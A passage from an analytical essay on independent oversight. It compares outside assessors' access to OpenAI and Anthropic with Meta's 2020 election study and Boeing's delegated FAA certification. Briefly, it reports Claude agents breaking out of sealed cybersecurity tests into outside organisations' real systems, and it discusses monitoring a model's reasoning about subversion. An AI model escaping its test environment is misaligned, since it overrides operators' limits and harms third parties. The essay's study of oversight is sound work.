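The prospect of more work creates a similar pressure to hold back. Transluce hopes for broader access early next year, and METR's second study depends on agreeing its scope with OpenAI, so both could be writing about OpenAI while negotiating with it. In the earlier arithmetic, a promised second phase raises V, the value of future access.

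As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo, METR and Transluce will mostly study models and tests, and Goodfire will help improve them. As in August, no outsider is assigned to find out who ignored a warning or approved a weak safeguard.

### Conversations and attestations

Apollo's announcement gives the most detail about contact with employees. OpenAI draws up a whitelist of staff the assessors may talk to. If someone not on the list contacts them, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

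The people on the list may be the right experts. But an employee who suspects that OpenAI left them off because of what they know cannot tell Apollo privately. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who makes contact first exposes their name to OpenAI, which fired three people a few weeks earlier over their handling of sensitive information. At Anthropic in 2025, METR could at least contact volunteers privately and approach other staff.

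Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October. Apollo does not need the attestation if it can find the gap in the system's logs. Without those logs, it asks OpenAI to confirm the statement. OpenAI can confirm it, correct it or decline. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

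This rule has advantages. Employees misremember things, and an auditor should not publish gossip as fact. A formal attestation also puts the company's name to a statement, whereas METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist in 2025. Apollo has the right to report a refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to answer.

But asking for the attestation can reveal who talked. If only three whitelisted people knew about the monitoring gap, OpenAI can narrow the source to those three as soon as Apollo asks. An assessor who wants to protect the engineer may decide not to ask, and then readers see neither the fact nor a refusal to attest to it. Apollo could reduce this risk by requesting attestations in large batches that mix what staff said in conversations with facts it found in documents.

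Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Slack access would partly make up for a restricted list of interviewees, because an auditor could read what staff had discussed before they knew anyone would check. Korbak used Slack to communicate with Greenblatt during the August inquiry, so OpenAI has given at least one outsider some use of it before.

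The publication terms are better than the staff terms. Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

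### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They received company computers, office space and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

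An Anthropic employee may talk to METR unless the subject falls under an exception, while an OpenAI employee who is not on the list has to involve the company first. Anthropic's rule is much closer to what METR proposed and to the clear guidance the fired OpenAI researchers wanted. It does not guarantee that Anthropic staff feel safe, but they at least know what they may discuss.

Anthropic gave up its veto and limited its redactions to narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

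In an early test of the agreement, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Even a narrow redaction category can cover nearly everything relevant to a particular question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material, and a study of research speed depends heavily on both. Anthropic would probably redact much less from a review of how its staff had responded to an incident.

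METR is also investigating incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet from supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and got into the real systems of outside organisations, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. METR had not listed a report on them by 5 November. When one appears, it will be a fairer comparison for the Hugging Face inquiry than the acceleration study is, because both investigations concern agents that broke out of tests. METR's proposed method for such investigations includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

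Only METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Assessors in the middle tier receive less access but can also publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which METR had left to others.

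Anthropic has an unusually strong reason for secrecy here, since details about biological weapons can help people make them. But it could protect those details with a right to remove them, without a general right of approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to please the company while writing.

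Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic's fees may not make it dependent, but it still has a reason to protect the partnership.

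Even METR's team is small for the job. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a cybersecurity company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some unread. That seems right if the aim is to check everything, and it resembles Wagner's argument that too much information can lead to capture. Six people can still examine a few important questions well if they choose the questions themselves and readers do not take the result as approval of the whole company.

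### The case for limits

The companies have good reasons not to show outsiders everything. Attackers could use details of weak safeguards, and every additional person with access is another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. METR believed the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it will be a more attractive target now that its staff can see internal information at Anthropic.

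Trade secrets can be very valuable in a race between a few companies, and a design idea is hard to protect once someone has understood it. OpenAI told the Journal that during the August inquiry, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property. Korbak took the other side of the internal argument, worrying that METR would get too little access.

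Helping auditors also takes staff time, as OpenAI pointed out in August when the investigators proposed a wider set of transcripts. This is a better argument for limiting meetings than for limiting access, since assessors who can search the data themselves ask employees to retrieve less of it.

OpenAI's remaining defence is that nobody has yet agreed standards for embedded assessments. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Starting small is reasonable, and OpenAI did more than the law clearly required. But Altman had promised employee-level access before these negotiations ended. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. Given Altman's promise, he asked colleagues why they were having the conversation at all.

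The three former employees argue that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They know the company well but are in a dispute with it. Mother Jones made a similar argument, objecting that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its content. The magazine's parent organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The article discloses the lawsuit, and readers can check most of the article's specific complaints against the assessors' announcements.

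Security and trade secrets justify some redactions but are a much weaker reason for a whitelist. The assessors already work under confidentiality terms in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI can remove secrets from their reports before publication. A whitelist does mean that fewer secrets reach the assessors, but it also makes them less likely to hear from someone who disagrees with the official account.

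Model architecture is the hardest case because it is among the most valuable secrets and also affects safety. The fired researchers had warned about new designs that let a model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down, which would leave safety staff with less to read. Anthropic keeps architecture off limits even to METR, and OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property. Apollo can still test whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, so it might notice that a new design had made monitoring harder, but only after OpenAI had trained the model.

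## Meta's election study with outside academics, 2020–2024

Academics who study social media faced many of the same problems six years earlier. In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced a partnership with 17 outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during that year's US presidential election. The academics in the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study had more control over publication than most of the AI assessors did. Even so, one of the study's best-known results had a gap that drew little attention until 2024, although nobody has shown that Meta's researchers tried to hide it.

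### Why the academics needed Meta's staff

Surveys are a poor guide to what people see on Facebook because people misremember. Comparing heavy and light consumers of partisan posts doesn't show how those posts affect people either, since people with extreme views may seek out more of them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers had little evidence from experiments on real feeds. Such an experiment changes the feed for a random group of users and compares them with users whose feed stays the same. Only Meta could do this for thousands of people and record what each one saw.

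Meta also kept control of the raw data. In a statement for Social Science One, an organisation that helps academics get data from companies, King and Persily said that only Facebook employees would have access to private data. The outside academics would work with data that had identities removed or was combined into totals.

The academics could have seen the raw data by becoming temporary Meta employees, as researchers who work with social media companies often do. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project, told Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* that they declined because they wanted no financial tie to Meta. Declining removed a conflict of interest but made them more dependent on insiders. They could check code and watch Meta researchers run an analysis on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data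 on their own computers.

King and Persily selected two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chose the other 15 academics, so Meta did not pick the group directly. But Wagner noted that its members came from scholars already connected with Social Science One, which had worked with Facebook since 2018, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them in advance. Some were long-standing critics of the company. The academics had less choice about their partners, and in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), Wagner described their work with dozens of Meta employees as an "arranged marriage".

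Meta paid for the study, providing $20 million according to the Columbia Journalism Review. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics took no pay and used their universities' resources to hire research assistants and their own public relations firm. Researchers in many other countries could not have afforded this.

Facebook (2020) published most of the project's other safeguards at the start. Each safeguard protected the academics from one kind of pressure but left a related decision to the company.

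| Safeguard | What it guarded against | What Meta still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Academics and Meta registered their plans before they had the data | Reporting only the convenient results | Whether to change Facebook during the study |
| Lead academics had the final say over analysis and text | Company staff softening a paper | Which data and experiments to offer |
| Meta had no veto over publication | Suppression of unwelcome results | Which confidential or personal details to remove |
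| Academics took no pay | A financial reason to please Meta | How much to spend on the study |
| Executives were not to see results until a few weeks before publication | Pressure from management | How to publicise the results |

### The chronological feed

The first four papers came out in July 2023. One of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms, the software that chooses which posts a user sees first. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random sample of consenting users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, while a control group kept the usual algorithm.

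Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. The chronological feed did not significantly change how polarised they were, what they knew about politics, or the other main attitudes the researchers measured.

Nyhan and colleagues ran a related experiment on the same dates with 23,377 Facebook users. They cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% in the treated group and found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

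Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as good news for the company, writing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Stroud replied that this was "not the statement we would make", in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. The papers included a warning that small changes in the last months of a heated election might be too little, too late to alter anyone's outlook. The academics controlled the text of the papers and had stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before them, but they could not control what Meta said about the papers.

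### Independence by permission

Meta had invited Wagner to document the research process. He spent more than 500 hours watching about 350 meetings, read drafts and emails, and conducted 41 interviews with people on the project. In an article in *Science* alongside the first papers, he concluded that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the arrangement was "independence by permission" and should not be a model for future collaborations. Clegg claimed that the academics had been fully independent throughout.

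Wagner could judge whether Meta's researchers pressured the academics in meetings, and he mostly saw open argument about methods, on which the academics had the final say. It was harder for him to know what Meta's staff left unsaid. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. "Researchers don't know what they don't know," he wrote in *Science*, adding that companies have no clear incentive to reveal everything.

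His best example concerns network data, which show who is connected to whom. The lead academics on one paper asked Meta for such data and did not get it. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics remarked that the data would have been nice to have. A Meta researcher replied that it would have been possible. The academic objected that Meta had said no, and the Meta researcher explained that another team on the project was using a different kind of network data.

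Wagner could not tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding, and either is plausible. For example, an academic might ask for a list of each participant's friends, and Meta's lawyers might refuse on privacy grounds. Meta might still be able to supply a score for how closely connected each participant's friends are to one another, which could answer the research question nearly as well. The Meta researcher who passed on the refusal would be telling the truth, but the academic, who has never seen a catalogue of what Meta stores, wouldn't know to ask for the score. The academics had nothing to compare with what Meta offered them, whereas the investigators at OpenAI in 2026 could check company-selected transcripts against the agents' message board.

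Meta also influenced the agenda. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. As a result, the first headlines were largely about how little Facebook's algorithm had changed people's beliefs. There were innocent reasons for this order. The experiments required less merging of datasets than the other papers, and journals favor results that show cause and effect. The academics agreed to the order, though they could have started with a broad study of the information that circulates on Facebook. That study's lead author was a junior academic who needed the publication for tenure.

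Meta's refusal to let the academics invent new features to test probably matters more than the order of publication, which changed no result. They could switch off ranking or show fewer posts of certain kinds, but they could not build and test a feed designed to lower polarisation. The finding that changes to the feed had little effect on attitudes therefore covers only the changes Meta was willing to make.

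### Sixty-three emergency changes

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged the chronological feed paper in *Science*. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's news feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the algorithm that the control group was using, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

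The original paper had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed, so a reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally filters out a lot of misinformation. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November 2020, until early March. They argued that the emergency changes could account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

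A rough calculation suggests how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, so that the algorithm's average over the experiment was 59.1. The experiment lasted 91 days, and 51 of them fell on or after 3 November. If the algorithm's usual share was a, and the emergency changes cut it by 24% for those 51 days, then

a × (40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 = 59.1,

which makes a about 68. The usual algorithm would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the figure would be 22%. On these assumptions the algorithm still filtered out misinformation in normal times, but less than the paper suggested.

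The assumptions are shaky because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and, as Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge, the amount of election misinformation may itself have surged. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked memo by congressional investigators, co-written by Jackson, that describes 12 of the 63 changes. Meta withdrew one of them, which demoted posts containing claims of voter fraud, on 30 November and others in early December, then restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. The control group's algorithm may therefore have changed several times during the experiment. But the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured lasted until March, so those 12 changes alone don't explain it well. A congressional committee has received the full list with dates, but the public has not.

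The challenge bears less directly on the finding about attitudes. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had partly toned down. It could have missed an effect if the usual algorithm divides people more than the toned-down version did, but the challenge provides no evidence that the usual algorithm is more divisive.

Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, replying that their results had always been relative to the algorithm in use at the time and that they had warned in the original paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the emergency measures. Wagner told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook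 news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Thorp decided the paper needed no correction but ran an editorial about the problem because he expected people to cite the paper before the 2024 election, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

These replies are compatible. The academics accurately cautioned that other algorithms might behave differently, but readers couldn't tell from that general warning that this one had changed halfway through.

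### How the gap survived, and what could have caught it

The Wall Street Journal had reported on the emergency measures in October 2020, and Platformer mentioned them when the papers came out. The academics could therefore have known that something had changed, whereas with the network data they didn't know what Meta could offer. But they would have needed insiders to tell them which changes affected the control group, on which dates and by how much. Meta's researchers could have answered every question they received and still left this out, if nobody asked about it and they did not see it as part of the experiment. The teams also had only a few months in 2020 to design the studies, register them and get ethical approval.

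Registration didn't help, because the academics had committed in advance to how they would analyse the data, but Meta hadn't committed to keeping its algorithm unchanged. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knows it is being studied could exploit this by improving its algorithm during the study. They don't accuse Meta of doing so, and the risk of unrest after the election was reason enough for the measures.

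The easiest remedy would have been for Meta to give the academics a dated log of every significant ranking change and publish it with the papers. The academics could then have compared the results before and after each change. In the rough calculation above, the algorithm's advantage over the chronological feed would have been about 32% before election day and 48% after it, a difference that should be visible in a sample this large. Nyhan and colleagues published a daily chart of like-minded content, which shows a brief jump on 2 and 3 November caused by a technical fault in their own experiment. A similar chart of untrustworthy content, with Meta's changes marked on it, would have made the problem hard to miss.

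A stronger design would have kept a third group of users on the September version of the algorithm throughout, to separate the effect of the emergency changes from the effect of ranking in general. But Meta would have had to leave those users without its extra protection against election lies, and an ethics board might well have refused to allow that.

The academics could also have asked Meta's staff to confirm in writing that they knew of nothing else that might affect the comparison, as METR later asked Anthropic to do in its assurance checklist. This would have worked only if staff felt free to answer. Wagner proposed legal protection for company researchers who share more about how their platforms work.

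Laws that require access would reduce researchers' need for a company's permission. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers internal data, including information about how their algorithms select content. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*, report that many platforms have interpreted the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed requests without clear reasons. Researchers can sometimes study a platform without the company's direct involvement. A later team did this with X's feed algorithm and found that it shifted political opinions, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. X is a different platform, so this result doesn't refute the Meta study.

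Bagchi and colleagues could make their challenge only because Meta had released the other dataset for general research. That dataset, which records views of web links on Facebook, gave them a second record of the same months, one that nobody had prepared for the experiment. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022. Meta also launched no comparable study of the 2024 election, and US senator Markey (2024) wrote to the company a week before the vote to ask why.

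## Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US regulator

Meta's researchers supplied data and answers, but the outside academics drew the conclusions. American aviation relies on insiders more heavily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States, and it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the approving. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority when the company was developing the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

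Boeing pays and supervises these vetted employees, but when they check a design or witness a test for the FAA, they represent the agency and must act independently of Boeing.

### From individual engineers to a company unit

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, partly because it has too few engineers to review every part of a new airliner. Manufacturers' engineers also tend to know the product better, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved with anything new or critical to safety.

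Under the older scheme, the FAA appointed engineers individually. Some worked for manufacturers, others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both schemes told The Seattle Times that under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates certification powers to a company, whose unit of employees carries out the work. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and could then appoint members of its unit with little FAA involvement. Members also communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly because the FAA wanted to handle fewer individual inquiries. An international review of the 737 MAX's certification found that this arrangement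 prevented the free communication of concerns.

Such layers can lose information even if everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concern reaches the FAA only if the employee, their colleagues and a company adviser each think it is worth passing on, and that each does so 70% of the time. About 34% of concerns would reach the FAA (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if the employee could report directly.

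The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff. About 24 were engineers, six of them senior. For each FAA engineer, there were roughly 60 Boeing employees certifying aircraft on the agency's behalf. The FAA engineers also had their own certification work.

### How the FAA lost sight of the flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

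Boeing staff had come across each part of this problem years earlier.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | Several delegated employees later knew of the test, but none told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, and a delegated employee agreed | The committee found no evidence that the employee told the FAA about the plan |
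| December 2015 | A delegated employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Within hours the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, but the officials who did so did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegated employee questioned repeated activation and the effect of faulty sensor data | Nothing; Boeing made minor adjustments |

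The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The redesign made the result even more important, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

An auditor who interviewed only a senior insider could have received honest but badly mistaken reassurance. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign but told committee staff that at the time he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to react.

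Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA at first kept the safety documents about MCAS, but later delegated those too. Describing MCAS as an addition to an older system probably made this easier, because the FAA had less reason to keep reviewing something that sounded familiar.

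The FAA's offices also shared information poorly, so what one knew about MCAS did not necessarily reach another. The officials who agreed to take MCAS out of the manual learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

In February 2021 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published an audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AVweb, it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, which led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

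### Concealment, or a bad scheme?

Some of this looks like concealment. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". The delegated employee, who was supposed to represent the FAA, accepted a plan to describe the software to outsiders in a way that would attract less scrutiny. Boeing later told the committee that staff at the meeting had merely decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that Boeing's letter left out the rest of the record, which showed that staff had agreed to use the name internally and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

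In another case, a delegated employee knew in 2017 that a warning light was not working on most 737 MAX aircraft. The light was meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, and the approved design required it on every aircraft. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling customers or the FAA about the fault, and the employee did not tell the FAA either.

In the cases of the simulator test and the 2016 flight test, no rule specifically required delegated staff to report the simulator result or pass on their general concerns. Boeing reviewed the question about repeated activation and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". The staff's job was to check compliance with rules, so a dangerous feature that broke no rule could pass. The committee acknowledged that some of the nondisclosures it documented did not violate FAA rules or guidance.

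The questions that delegated employees asked in 2015 and 2016 are the best evidence that the scheme itself was at fault. These employees noticed the weaknesses that later contributed to the crashes and raised them with colleagues, who explained them away. The FAA needed a way to hear about such worries before Boeing had settled them internally, and more honest staff would not have provided one. The same episodes also support using insiders, since Boeing's engineers spotted problems that the FAA's staff had missed.

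Republicans on the committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harsher judgments therefore deserve some caution, but many of its main facts come from Boeing's own emails and test records. The inspector general also found serious weaknesses in delegation.

The committee also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, saying that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over their own technical experts on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. A survey the FAA ran of its safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020 supports part of this. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One wrote that dealing with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only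 a quarter of the safety staff responded, and discontented people may have been more likely to do so. Still, the answers suggest that the FAA could not have solved the problem just by taking the work back from Boeing.

### Two masters

In November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated staff about pressure. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, though more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it. The survey covered several airliners, so the figures don't show how much pressure the 737 MAX team felt. According to Bloomberg, the committee received the results from an individual, not through Boeing's formal handover of documents. Teal and another former head of the programme told committee staff that they knew of the survey but did not see undue pressure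 as a significant issue.

The FAA's 2015 settlement with Boeing over a series of quality and compliance problems required that the two most senior people in the Boeing unit that certified aircraft for the agency not advocate for the company. The FAA also wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible pressure on the unit's staff, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Probing Boeing 737 Max Seek Safety Agency’s Employee Survey Records* (2020).

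The complaints continued after the crashes. Aviacionaldia (2021) reported that in an FAA survey between May and July 2021, 35% of the employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it took the matter very seriously and was working to protect the unit's independence. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1% of delegated staff expressed some concern in a later survey that Boeing commissioned, and that the number of concerns appeared to be falling. The figures of 39%, 35% and 24.1% are weak evidence of improvement because the surveys used different questions and methods.

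A delegated employee who gives in to pressure has little to fear from the FAA. The agency can remove someone who performs the role badly, but it does so rarely and slowly. In one case under the older scheme, the FAA refused to renew an engineer's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns about the engineer's work.

### The 2020 law in practice

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, supervisors at airliner manufacturers can face civil penalties for interfering with delegated employees' work for the FAA. New members of units like Boeing's need FAA approval, and neither the company nor the agency may forbid contact between them and FAA staff. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems that act without a pilot's command, which addresses the silence about MCAS.

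Older rules already required companies to protect delegated staff from interference and conflicting duties, but Boeing staff still reported pressure in 2016. The new protections therefore needed testing in practice.

The act ordered a review by an expert panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings. By then Boeing had separated the management of its delegated unit from its design engineers and appointed a neutral adviser for the unit's members. The panel found that the new structure reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not eliminate them.

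A company could still retaliate, mostly through ordinary management decisions such as setting an employee's salary or place on the list for furlough (temporary layoff). Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their managers' behaviour changed or they received new assignments they had not asked for. Others officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Company supervisors, who controlled pay and careers, also took part in the annual audits of how well employees did their work for the FAA.

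A ban on interference is hard to enforce against conduct like this. Threatening an engineer plainly breaks the rule, but a manager who gives the engineer an average pay rise and a duller project may have a legitimate reason, and the engineer can seldom prove otherwise. Employees also did not trust Boeing's internal reporting system to keep them anonymous, and in some cases managers could end up investigating complaints from their own teams. Koenig (2024) reported the panel's finding that employees doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

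In April 2024, SPEEA (2024), the union for many Boeing engineers, alleged that managers had retaliated against two delegated employees who had insisted that Boeing re-evaluate earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 to take account of a new FAA advisory. Only the union's account is available. One of the employees had since left the company. The union said it needed the report Boeing had sent the FAA about the incident to help the other employee appeal, and it filed a labour complaint to obtain it.

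The panel also found pressure from the FAA. FAA staff sometimes asked delegated employees for information outside their official role, for example about suppliers, and the panel told the agency to stop pressing for it. The House committee, by contrast, had wanted information to flow more freely. The two positions are compatible if employees may volunteer any concern but don't have to act as the FAA's general source of information inside Boeing. FAA interviewees also described cases in which FAA managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the delegated employees, without consulting either.

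The panel itself depended on Boeing. Its members signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, which kept proprietary material out of the report and prevented them from using assistants to go through documents. They sent all requests through two Boeing contacts, and the company arranged interview logistics. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. One member managed the FAA office responsible for Boeing's certification, and so had a stake in the report's findings about the agency. The report is critical all the same, and its findings on retaliation are probably more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it, since frightened employees had good reason to say little.

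The FAA accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations in its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*.

### Returning powers to Boeing

In 2019, after the crashes, the FAA withdrew Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. Each certificate confirms that a single finished aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA withdrew the same right for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's wider authorization for three years.

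From 29 September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). The agency reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue them for all new aircraft of both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

This was a sensible test, and few of the other cases offer anything like it. The same factories were producing the same models, and the FAA could compare its own results with Boeing's. But Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them, so its staff had good reason to be careful. The test also checked only whether Boeing had built each aircraft properly, so a faultlessly built 737 MAX with the original MCAS would have passed. As Airways pointed out, the decision does not concern approval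 of the underlying designs.

### The case for keeping delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to US airlines' safety record. From 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers' employees were doing much of the certification work, these airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation routinely lets dangerous aircraft through. It does not prove that delegation is safe, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, and because it leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

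Replacing the scheme would also be expensive. If delegated work took up a quarter of each employee's time (a figure invented for illustration), 1,500 employees would be doing the work of 375 full-time staff, more than eight times the size of the FAA office that oversaw them. The FAA would have to recruit many of the replacements from manufacturers, but the panel found that experienced engineers were scarce in the industry and that the FAA was struggling to keep its own. Once the recruits left the manufacturers, their knowledge of current designs would start to go out of date.

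A more realistic reform is to delegate less of what is new and supervise the rest better. But the inspector general found it unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's unit, and Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA still had limited engineering resources. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the audit's recommendations.

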